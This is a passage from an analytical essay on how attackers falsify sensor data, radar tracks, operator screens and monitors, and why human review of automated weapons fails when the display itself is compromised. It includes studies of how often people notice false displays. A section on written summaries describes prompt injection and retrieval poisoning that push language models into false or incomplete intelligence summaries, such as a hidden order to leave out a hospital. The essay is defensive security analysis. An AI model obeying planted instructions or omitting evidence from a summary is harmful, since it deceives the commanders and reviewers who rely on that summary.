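Nobody knows how the users reacted. Symantec suspects that an expert could have noticed something, because the malware changed single outputs without adjusting others that depend on them. In the malware's list of rules, the rules for one older version of the software come after those for a newer version. If the attackers added rules in the order they needed them, a puzzled user may have gone back to the older version, leading the attackers to target it too, but the order of the list is weak evidence for this. The victim's identity is also uncertain, although SentinelOne points to public reports that Iran used LS-DYNA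 in work relevant to nuclear weapons.

### The data link

An attacker on the network between the controller and the operator station can change the messages that pass between them without altering either device. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* reports the best experiment on this. In 2017, Kleinmann, Amichay and colleagues attacked a real operator station and 11 real controllers in a test laboratory of the Israel Electric Corporation. The laboratory imitated a substation that feeds two power lines. Each controller reported the voltage and current at one switch. The switches moved only when the operator clicked on them, as in the company's real control system.

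In the first attack, the team replaced the voltage and current readings from six controllers with zeros, for 18 seconds and later for another 14. Another controller was simulating the electricity, using measurements from a real circuit. The top line went dead on the screen while the simulated electricity continued to flow through it. An operator who saw this on a real grid would begin opening and closing switches to restore power to customers who had never lost it.

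The second attack also reversed the operator's commands. About 35 seconds after the false fault appeared, the operator ordered a switch to open. The attack changed this to an order to close, which presumably did nothing because the switch was already closed. But the screen showed readings that fitted an open switch, so the troubleshooting appeared to be having some effect. Fifteen seconds later, the operator ordered the switch to close again. This time the attack sent "open", which cut the line and caused a real blackout, while the screen showed normal current everywhere, as if the repair had worked.

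A third version changed only the requests the operator station sent. The controllers responded accurately to the altered requests, and the screen again showed a fault.

Security tools for industrial networks check for messages with an odd length or timing, or for readings that make no physical sense. Kleinmann and colleagues altered the contents of messages the system was already sending, and their false readings described a fault that occurs naturally. They argue that such tools would miss the first two attacks, and that a detector close to the controllers could catch the third. They concede that an ordinary network monitor could have noticed how they intercepted the traffic. Their attacks assume an attacker who has already got past that monitor and knows the plant well.

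The experiment is better evidence about equipment than about people, because customers would soon call a working control room. But it is the closest industrial parallel to deceiving a reviewer who approves strikes. The attacker showed a trained person a familiar emergency, and that person gave the equipment every command.

Drones have similar weak points. Sharifi and colleagues report that an attacker on a small drone's radio link can change its commands or status data in transit, and that video feeds are often unencrypted. One experiment they cite exploited a drone's Wi-Fi connection, which used an encryption scheme long known to be easy to break. Their survey covers civilian drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Military links are generally better protected, but cheap commercial models are also common on battlefields.

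### Radar data

Many radars pass on each detection as a message that gives the object's position, speed and type, and whether it is hostile. An attacker who can edit these messages can mislead the operator by changing a word in the description of a real aircraft, without having to create a false one.

For *RadArnomaly* (2021), Cohen, Levy and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University worked with the Israeli radar maker ELTA and altered copies of about 90,000 messages from four working radars. One simulated attack could relabel aerial objects as ground objects. Another relabelled friendly objects as hostile and hostile ones as friendly, which could lead a crew to fire on its own side or ignore an enemy. They applied each false label to an object's whole track, because an operator would probably disregard a label that flickered. They also switched alerts on and off, and deleted runs of at least ten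 detections so that an object would disappear for a while.

To do this in practice, an attacker would need to control the radar's computer or the network that carries its messages. Cohen and colleagues suggest that malicious code could already be in the radar when it is delivered, or that someone with physical access could replace a network switch with a compromised one.

Cohen and colleagues wanted to build a detector, a neural network that learns which combinations of values normally occur together. When they tested it on a radar it had not been trained on, it caught 76 per cent of the false object types, 91 per cent of the false friend-or-enemy labels and 96 per cent of the false alerts. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a real attack, because the simulated attacker picked the false values at random, whereas a real one could choose values that fit the object's speed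 and height. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the detector would also give eight false warnings a minute on a radar that sends 400 detections a minute. Cohen and colleagues call this practical, but it seems like a lot for a crew that also has to watch an airspace.

Ships are easier to attack in one respect, because the standard messages between a ship's radar antenna and its display include no proof of who sent them. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* that malware on the bridge network can exploit this. A crude attack fills the screen with echoes, so the crew knows at once that the radar is useless. A more careful attack adds or removes a single ship. Any radar that follows the standards should be vulnerable to added ships but not to removed ones, because its display has to add new echoes to the old ones and may not erase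 them. However, the commercial radar in the researchers' laboratory mishandled certain unusual messages, which let them delete ships as well.

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a careful officer compares those broadcasts with the radar. The malware also forged matching broadcasts on the bridge network, so a ghost ship on the radar had a name and a course on the other instruments. The officer could still look out of the window, so Longo and colleagues describe malware that can wait for darkness before it acts.

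Getting the malware aboard is the hard part. A ship's navigation network usually has no internet connection, so the attacker would have to use a maintenance visit or a software update, and the malware would have to work without remote control. Longo and colleagues think this takes a well-resourced attacker, such as a state or a criminal organisation. They ran their experiments in a simulated environment, but according to an account they cite, a security consultancy testing a real ship in late 2017 got into its radar workstation from the internet and deleted targets from the display.

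### The air-defence picture over Syria

The most famous story about a falsified military display is among the least certain. On the night of 6 September 2007, Syria's air defences failed to stop Israeli aircraft from destroying a building in eastern Syria that the American government later identified as a nuclear reactor. Everything published about what the Syrian radar operators saw comes from unconfirmed press reports or from people who were not there.

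That autumn David Fulghum, a reporter for *Aviation Week*, wrote that American officials and industry sources believed Israel had used something like Suter, a secretive American programme for breaking into air-defence networks from the air. Those sources said Suter sends streams of data into the enemy's antennas, which lets its users watch what the enemy's radars detect, insert false targets, or take over as the network's administrator and point the radars away from approaching aircraft.

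If that description is right, the attacker can get in through the antenna, without an internet connection or a spy with a USB stick. This is plausible, since GAO lists radio and radar receivers among the routes into American weapons that the officials in charge of those weapons may overlook.

Accounts of the effect conflict. In their book *Cyber War* (2010), the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake describe Syrian screens that showed an empty sky while the aircraft passed overhead. A later *Aviation Week* article reported that the attack began with bombs and electronic jamming against a single radar site near the Turkish border, and that the whole Syrian radar system then went off the air for a time. If the radar system did go off the air, the attack was a denial of view rather than the manipulation of view that Clarke and Knake describe. They offer three explanations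 of how Israel might have done it, which suggests that they didn't know.

Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but did not settle whether it involved such an attack. The case is good evidence that American specialists thought one was possible in 2007, but weak evidence that one took place.

### The operator station

An attacker who controls the operator's computer can change what it displays without understanding the radar or the network behind it. The attacker can also watch the operator react. This has happened in tests of American weapons.

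GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapons under development that had undergone operational testing had weaknesses that could make their missions fail. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw in real time, manipulated the system, and watched how they responded. A third team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete the system's data.

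None of this required great skill, and the testers mostly used basic tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Other teams found passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults. The developers of one system had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in its previous assessment.

The operators' reactions are more relevant here than the break-ins. Nobody noticed one team that worked inside a system for several weeks, or another that was deliberately noisy. When a team rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. They had learned to ignore the symptoms, much as the staff at Natanz had after years of breakages. In another test, intrusion detection software correctly detected the team, but its warning light was always red and the operators had stopped looking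 at it. Operators would probably also stop looking at a radar monitor that gave eight false warnings a minute.

GAO does not report that any team showed a crew a false tactical picture. The testers had most of what they needed to do so, since they could alter data and put whatever they liked on the screen. But a believable fake aircraft is much harder to produce than a message about two quarters, because it has to move realistically and match the other screens. GAO also withheld the weapons' names, so readers can't tell whether any of them fires without a person's approval.

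These tests are old, and the Pentagon has since tightened its rules, though progress was slow at first. In March 2021 GAO examined the contracts for five weapons programmes and found that three had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO had already warned in 2018 that the Pentagon probably owned a whole generation of weapons designed without enough thought about cybersecurity, and weapons stay in service for decades. Officials on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install a security fix within 21 days, but that testing one properly could take months.

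### The monitor

Even if the operator station has not been compromised, the picture still has to pass through the monitor. A modern monitor contains a small computer that draws the brightness menu and other settings over the image. In *A Monitor Darkly*, a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2016, Ang Cui, Jatin Kataria and a colleague from Red Balloon Security showed that an attacker could reprogram this computer.

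Researchers altered the software inside a popular Dell monitor so that it could read the pixels the computer sent and draw different ones on top. They turned a status light on a power plant's control screen from green to red, and made an almost empty PayPal account appear to hold a large balance. The computer had sent the correct picture each time, so an administrator who logged in remotely or took a screenshot would have found nothing wrong.

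To install the altered software, an attacker needs either a few minutes of physical access to the monitor or control of the operator station it is plugged into. An attacker who controls the station could already falsify the picture there, but the monitor is still a useful hiding place because it keeps its software when a technician wipes the computer and reinstalls everything.

The method is limited because a monitor receives only pixels, without any information about which of them represent an aircraft. The attacker has to know where the important items appear on the screen. The Red Balloon team found that their changes appeared rather slowly, and suggested that industrial control screens would be the best targets because they hardly change. A status light or mode indicator always sits in the same place, so a compromised monitor could falsify it quite easily. Moving a hostile track smoothly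 across a map that the operator can scroll and zoom would be much harder. An attacker could therefore plausibly use the monitor to hide that a weapon is in automatic mode, but would struggle to use it to invent a target.

### Written summaries

Commanders read reports as well as maps, and language models now write some of what they read. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the agency had begun to circulate intelligence products that no human had worked on. A model can condense hundreds of reports into a page, which then becomes part of the commander's view of the situation.

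An attacker can falsify such a page without breaking into any system. The model reads whatever the intelligence service collects, including text written by an enemy, such as captured documents and social media posts. Language models do not reliably separate the material they are summarising from instructions hidden inside it. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Kai Greshake and colleagues, 2023) showed that text planted in a document or web page could make AI assistants give users false summaries of it. An order to leave out any mention of a hospital, which a human analyst would ignore, can change what a model writes.

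An attacker can mislead a model without hidden instructions. Many systems search a large collection for relevant passages and then have the model answer from what they find. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five false texts per question in collections of up to millions of texts, and the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The planted texts matched the question so closely that the search picked them ahead of the genuine ones.

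Both experiments used civilian systems, and newer models resist hidden instructions better than those of 2023. It is also harder to get text into a military collection than into a public encyclopedia. There is no well-documented public case of an enemy falsifying a commander's summary this way. But the accidental false report that put American aircraft in the air for the boarding of a Chinese ship shows that an AI-assisted error can affect military operations.

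A planted text can work either like a decoy or like a falsified display. If an enemy plants a forged order and the model summarises it faithfully, the forgery is a decoy, like an inflatable tank, and analysts have always had to deal with decoys. If a hidden instruction in the text makes the model leave out a genuine report, the summary works like a falsified display because it no longer matches the evidence it came from. Readers could discover this only by checking the original reports, but they rely on the summary because they don't have time to read them.

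| Point | Access the attacker needs | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | A transmitter within radio range | University of Texas test on a yacht, 2013 |
| Controller | A connection to a controller exposed to the internet | Iranian-affiliated campaign against American plants, 2026 |
| Computation | Malware on the computers that run the calculation | fast16, from about 2005; victim unknown |
| Data link | A position on the network between the controllers and the operator station | Israeli electricity company's test laboratory, 2017 |
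| Radar data | Control of the radar's computer or its network | Simulated attacks on data from four radars, 2021, and on a ship's radar, 2022 |
| Air-defence picture | Reportedly a radio signal into the radar's antenna | Syria, 2007; unconfirmed press reports |
| Operator station | A login, sometimes with a default password | American weapons tests, 2012–2017; no false tactical picture reported |
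| Monitor | A few minutes with the monitor, or control of the attached computer | Red Balloon Security's demonstration, 2016 |
| Written summary | Text planted where the model will read it | Experiments on civilian systems, 2023 and 2024 |

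## Why human review fails when the display is part of the attack

A reviewer makes an automated weapon safer by catching its mistakes. This works only if the reviewer's errors are at least partly independent of the machine's. If two people proofread a contract and each independently misses one typo in ten, together they should miss about one in a hundred. But if the first person retypes the contract so that its typos look like correct text, and the second reads only that copy, the second reading adds very little.

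A reviewer who sees a true picture can judge it partly independently of the software. Software may label a school bus as a missile launcher because of its outline, while a person looking at the same picture notices children getting off. When an attacker falsifies the picture, interpreting it correctly leads to the wrong answer. Even an alert, well-trained and unhurried reviewer may then agree with the software, because both rely on the same false picture.

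### Four lies and the reviewers they defeat

An attacker defeats a reviewer who monitors a weapon, or who can only veto its strikes, by hiding the fault, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. For example, a patrolling drone might leave its permitted area while the map still shows it on the planned route.

When a reviewer must approve each strike, an attacker can give them a reason to fire by inventing a target or by relabelling a real object, such as a friendly aircraft, as hostile. A deceived reviewer gives the weapon a genuine order, so the attacker doesn't have to forge one. Requiring approval is vulnerable to this attack even though it is usually considered the strictest form of human control.

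The attacker can also leave the target's identification accurate and falsify its context. A strike on a real, correctly labelled missile launcher may still be unlawful because of who is nearby. An attacker could remove a hospital from the map, shift the target's position by one street, or replay footage of an empty courtyard. This defeats both reviewers who approve strikes and reviewers who veto them, because both have to weigh the likely harm to civilians. It is also hard to notice, since the screen still identifies the launcher correctly.

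A false report that the weapon has aborted its strike is especially harmful because it deceives even a reviewer who has spotted the problem and ordered the abort. The reviewer believes the danger is over and turns to something else while the strike continues.

A display misled operators in this way, by accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The control system signaled it to close, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command, not the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

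The unusually hot pipe behind the valve was a clue, but the plant had already had a leak there, so the high temperature looked familiar to the operators. They also made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, because a gauge reading led them to think the system was too full.

A weapon's abort indicator could mislead the operator if it changed when the operator station sent the command rather than when the weapon turned away. An attacker could then block the command, and the display would still report an abort without the attacker having to forge anything. If the indicator waits for the weapon's confirmation, the attacker must also forge the confirmation. Kleinmann and colleagues did something similar in their electricity laboratory, where they reversed an operator's commands and displayed readings that matched the original commands.

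### How much protection the reviewer loses

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a false view can make. Suppose a weapon under attack makes an error in 5 per cent of engagements, and each error leads to a wrong strike unless the reviewer catches it. With a true view, the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, so 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent, of engagements end in a wrong strike.

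Now suppose that the attacker also controls the view in half of those errors, and that the reviewer catches only 5 per cent of the errors hidden by a false view. The share becomes

0.05 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.02625,

or about 2.6 per cent. In 10,000 engagements, the weapon makes 500 errors. The reviewer lets through 50 of them with a true view throughout, and about 260 when the attacker controls half of the views. The same person, with the same skill, goes from stopping nine errors in ten to stopping fewer than half.

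In general, the share of engagements that end in a wrong strike is

*W* = *p* × [(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × *d*].

Here *p* is the share of engagements in which the machine errs, and *f* is the share of those errors in which the attacker has falsified the view. The reviewer misses a share *m* of errors when the view is true and a share *d* when it is falsified.

Better reviewers hardly help in this example. If training eliminated the reviewer's errors when the view is true, so that *m* fell to zero, *W* would fall only from 2.6 to 2.4 per cent. Reducing *f* from a half to a tenth would lower *W* to 0.9 per cent with the same reviewer.

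Timing matters as much as the number of false views. Falsifying the view in half of the machine's errors means falsifying it in 2.5 per cent of all engagements. If an attacker chose that 2.5 per cent at random, the machine would be right in most of them, *f* would be only 0.025, and *W* would be about 0.6 per cent. The attacker raises *W* to 2.6 per cent by falsifying the view only when the machine errs.

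The formula can overstate the value of human review because it includes only the wrong strikes a reviewer prevents. A deceived reviewer can also cause wrong strikes by overruling a machine that was right, and so could in principle be worse than no reviewer.

### The report on a Chinese ship

People who all rely on the same faulty data can lose their independence even without an attacker. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and it nearly led American forces to board the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

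*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

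Everyone who received that report could have questioned it, but extra readers added little protection because they all read the same text. The format probably made things worse, because readers are more likely to doubt an answer in a chat window than one that looks like an ordinary intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

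Human review eventually caught the mistake when, shortly before the planned operation, officials checked the intelligence behind the report. They could do this because they had access to more than the summary. If an enemy had planted the same false claim about the cargo in the underlying intelligence, their check might have confirmed the error.

The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. The published accounts describe a mistake, not sabotage.

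### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible.

The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a Decoder article that draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the military's official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The *New York Times* found that the imagery used was seven years old.

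Old imagery like this has much the same effect as a replay. The pictures were genuine, so a test for tampering would have found nothing wrong, but they no longer showed what was there. A reviewer who checked the target against the database would have found a match, because the target had come from the database.

It is less clear whether anyone carried out such a check. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has established whether the vetting took place. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, and they were still waiting for an official explanation in March, according to *Military Times*.

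If nobody vetted the target, Minab is an example of missing review and offers little evidence of how review fails on shared data. According to Σγούρδου (2026), in *Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ με τις 168 νεκρές μαθήτριες*, CNN reported in July that American personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, they had a reason to distrust the data, which further complicates the use of Minab as an example.

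The role of AI is also disputed. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform with Anthropic's Claude model built in, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who said people were at fault. By September, Bloomberg listed Maven among the causes, along with outdated data and satellite images, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026).

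The Pentagon's investigation might settle some of this. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

Even if a person chose the school, the pace of the campaign left less time to question old data. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so no single reviewer has to match that rate, but Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is weakening without much notice.

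Maven also takes in more than 179 data feeds, but the amount of independent evidence about any particular building depends on how many of those feeds separately record what the building is now. At Minab, the one note that might have saved the school was in a tool that the target database could not read.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. This could catch an obviously old entry, but if the system consults the same database again, it may get the same wrong answer. Some targeting experts would prefer an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. This is more likely to expose a mistake because the data come from a different source.

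### Does the attacker have to break in twice?

A reasonable objection is that this attack is hard to carry out. To get a wrongful strike past a reviewer, the attacker has to make the weapon err and falsify the view at the same moment. If the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each system, and the two chances are independent, the chance of breaking into both is one in a hundred. The false view also has to match the weapon's error closely enough to be believable. Stuxnet gives this objection some support, since Langner estimates that well over half of its development cost went into disguise.

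But the multiplication is valid only if the two systems are separate, and a weapon and its display often share software or a network. If one break-in gives access to both, the chance is back to one in ten. At Natanz, the controller that ran the valves also supplied the data on the operators' screen. In a radar system, an attacker who edits one message can change both the label the software uses and the icon the crew sees. GAO described testers who took full control of a weapon system within a day, and they had probably reached its displays too.

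Some attacks don't need to compromise the weapon itself. False sensor data can make sound software err, and the reviewer's screen then shows the same false data. If the weapon fires whenever a reviewer approves, falsifying the display alone may be enough.

Reviewers also see the evidence for a proposed strike only after software has collected, filtered, translated and classified it. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a study of this process by Airwars, a non-profit that investigates civilian harm in war. The study follows a hypothetical strike through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. Co-author Sophia Goodfriend of Cambridge University gives the example of an operator who sees a machine translation of a social media post and has no way to check it. An attacker who corrupted the translation could mislead both the targeting software and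 the operator.

So the objection is strong for a weapon whose display has its own sensors and network, but weak for one that runs everything through a single platform. Outsiders can't tell which kind is more common, because militaries rarely publish how their systems are connected. The popularity of Maven, nicknamed the Pentagon's "everything app", suggests that at least the American military is moving towards integration.

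### The case for keeping a human

None of this shows that militaries should remove the reviewer. In the invented example, removing the reviewer would raise the share of wrong strikes from 2.6 to 5 per cent. Even if the attacker falsified the display for every error, the reviewer would still catch a few.

The best argument for human judgment is that people know things that did not come from the screen. When Stanislav Petrov's computers reported five American missiles in 1983, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more. A false display could not have changed that knowledge. But an attacker who knows what a reviewer expects can still deceive them with a display that matches it.

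In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

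Ramos accepts that AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he argues that it should only inform a decision to kill, because close ground combat requires judgment that computers can't supply. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier decides which by weighing behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns.

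This is persuasive about soldiers who can see the child for themselves, but less so about a reviewer on another continent who can judge only from what the display shows. Ramos's own story also suggests that evidence that seems to agree can mislead. He had three sources, but the intercepts may have led his men to expect an enemy where they saw movement, which would make the sources less independent than they appeared.

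He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason for caution even there.

Keating is more sceptical of what a human in the loop achieves. Besides the Chinese ship and Minab, he cites the Israeli military's use of Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Keating attributes such failures largely to automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, and suggests that human behaviour may be a bigger risk than the AI's.

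Ramos argues that a human is necessary and Keating that a human is not sufficient, so they can both be right, despite what their titles imply. They differ over how much a person's presence is worth, which depends heavily on what that person can see. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, wants militaries to require human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. Such a rule would do little against a falsified display if the person verified the strike on the same screen that showed the proposal.

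Ramos also cares about responsibility. After the shooting in 2009, he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision. A reviewer deceived by a false display would still be logged as having approved the strike, but would have based that approval on something that was never there.

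## How often people notice a false display

The invented example above assumed that a reviewer catches only 5 per cent of the errors that a false view hides. Nobody appears to have published a real figure for weapons, but researchers have tested false displays on pilots, drone operators, military officers and radiologists. The share who noticed ranged from almost none to all. Expertise explains little of this range. Whether people could still see something true to compare with the display seems to matter more.

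### Radiologists and altered scans

The lowest detection rates come from medicine. *CT-GAN* (2019), by Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues, describes software that adds lung tumours to a CT scan or removes them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre, and uses a neural network to fill the gap with a tumour or healthy-looking tissue that fits the surroundings. The process needs no human help, so malware inside a hospital's network could alter a scan before a doctor opens it.

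Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans and spent about ten minutes on each. Nobody told them that the experiment involved tampering. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed every tumour from another 30. The attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time with added tumours and 95.8 per cent of the time with removed ones. In 89 of 90 readings of a healthy patient's scan with added tumours, the radiologist diagnosed cancer. They thought a third of the false tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist mentioned noise in a single image, and nobody reported anything else odd.

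These were competent readers. On the 20 scans that nobody had altered, they made one mistake in 60 diagnoses.

The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fakes in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70 per cent for added tumours, but only to 90 per cent for removed ones. Only two of the radiologists' 30 individual verdicts on places where a tumour had been removed were right. They also reported five removals that had never happened.

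This difference makes sense because radiologists can examine a false tumour, and one learned to recognise a pattern in several of them, while a removed tumour leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. A weapon reviewer who had been warned of tampering would probably face the same problem, and might suspect an invented target but not a map with a hospital deleted. The fakes date from 2019, and image generators have improved greatly since.

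Three radiologists is a small sample, but Mirsky and colleagues argue that the three agreed so closely that adding more would probably not have changed the result. If so, a second reviewer would probably not solve the problem. Software would not have helped either, since a prize-winning cancer-detection model diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients with false tumours.

### Airline pilots approaching a runway

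Pilots did much better when they could see the runway. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and attacked three of the aircraft's systems. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

One attack falsified the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at an angle of about three degrees. The simulated attacker moved the beam's touchdown point just over two kilometres, to the far end of the runway. An aircraft that followed the false beam flew 107 metres too high, but its instruments showed a perfect approach and no alarm sounded.

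All 30 pilots noticed a problem before landing. Twenty-six abandoned their first approach, but they did so late, at an average height of 930 feet (about 280 metres), with little more than a minute left before touchdown. The other four saw that they were too high and corrected by eye. Many pilots said that everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which shine red or white depending on whether an aircraft is too low or too high. The attack could not affect these lights because they do not use the radio beam.

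Several pilots thought they would have struggled in poor visibility. Some added that a beam aimed short of the runway would have been much more dangerous, because the approach might have looked normal until the aircraft was about to touch down.

The other two attacks falsely indicated danger. One set off the ground-proximity alarm, which signals the pilot to pull up, when the aircraft was about 500 feet above the ground. Twenty pilots climbed away. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognised the alarm as false. On the next approach, 19 of the 20 who had climbed away ignored the alarm or switched it off.

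The last attack put false aircraft on the collision-avoidance display, which then ordered the pilot to climb or descend. Most pilots worked out that the aircraft were not real, partly because pilots normally get such an order at most once a year. They still obeyed an average of 4.5 orders before turning the system down, because the rules require it and a mistake could kill everyone on board. An air-defence crew may likewise strongly suspect that a missile warning is false and still feel obliged to act on it.

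Earlier work on pilots is consistent with this. Smith and colleagues describe one study in which pilots under attack lost some of their capacity to monitor the aircraft, and warnings helped. In another, pilots faced several attacks on navigation and flight-management systems during a single flight and identified most but not all of them.

### Student pilots who suspected a broken instrument

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than working out what it is. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna, falsifying its navigation readings without triggering any alarm. On a flight to Fort Myers in Florida, the false readings led pilots towards the wrong one of the city's two airports. On an approach to Tampa, they led pilots towards the wrong one of two parallel runways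 and showed too high a speed. After a take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed dropped to zero. The view through the windscreen stayed accurate, although the researchers hid it with bad weather at Tampa.

The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. Beginners took 52.3 seconds and the most experienced group took 42.0. The study doesn't report what share of all the students noticed, so its results aren't directly comparable with the radiologists'.

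In every flight, all the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Some then carried out the procedure for a fault that did not exist. The researchers separately classified students who lost control of the situation, for example by diving steeply to regain speed the aircraft had never lost. More experienced students lost control less often but were no less likely to look for evidence that confirmed their first guess.

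On the flight to Fort Myers, a moving map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's real position, because the researchers could not alter it in their simulator. The students could have seen the diversion by comparing the two screens. Across the three flights, though, they gave 70.7 per cent of their attention to the main flight display and a few related figures. Those who looked at these more tended to take longer to notice the problem, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.189) and accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in how long they took.

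Before flying, the students answered questions about their understanding of GPS and its risks, which may have hinted at what was coming. The simulated failure was also unrealistic for a GPS attack. A real Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, so a false satellite signal alone would not make the airspeed reading drop to zero. The flight from Daytona Beach is therefore better evidence about false instruments in general than about GPS.

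### Drone operators comparing video with a map

A team at Duke University had participants supervise several simulated drones on a screen with a map and a camera window. The map showed each drone's reported position, which an attacker could falsify, while the camera showed the ground actually beneath the drone. From time to time, the system prompted participants to open the video and judge whether it matched the map.

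In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues report 641 of these checks by 36 people. Participants compared road patterns in 59.3 per cent of the checks and were wrong in 15.0 per cent of those. In the rest, they relied on terrain, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent, or landmarks, with an error rate of 19.3 per cent. These rates imply that about 17 per cent of all the checks were wrong, counting both missed attacks and false alarms.

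*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results from the same platform. In 65 per cent of sessions, operators detected more than 80 per cent of the attacks, but 17 per cent of participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) identified two dominant strategies and found no significant difference between them in correct detections, so there is little reason to train everyone in a single method.

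This result is probably close to the best people can do at this task. The operators knew that attacks were possible, had a true picture to check, and were reminded to check it. A supervisor in the field may have none of these advantages. An attacker who wants to avoid automatic detection also has to push the drone off course slowly, so the ground in the video may at first look much like the ground on the map.

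Elfar and colleagues tried to help people judge correctly more often by choosing better moments for the checks. They showed people 100 pairs of locations, asked how similar each pair looked, and used the answers to train a model that predicts where a person is likely to judge correctly. Their software then plans the drone's route and the timing of the checks together. A check over a distinctive road junction is more useful than one over fields that all look alike.

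None of this works if the attacker also controls the video.

### Air Force officers and a silent alarm

In the experiment closest to military supervision, 32 US Air Force officers ran eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. An automated monitor called a sentinel was supposed to alert them to cyber attacks, but it missed a real attack in some missions and raised a false alarm in others. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues graded how desirable each response was (*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operation*, 2019).

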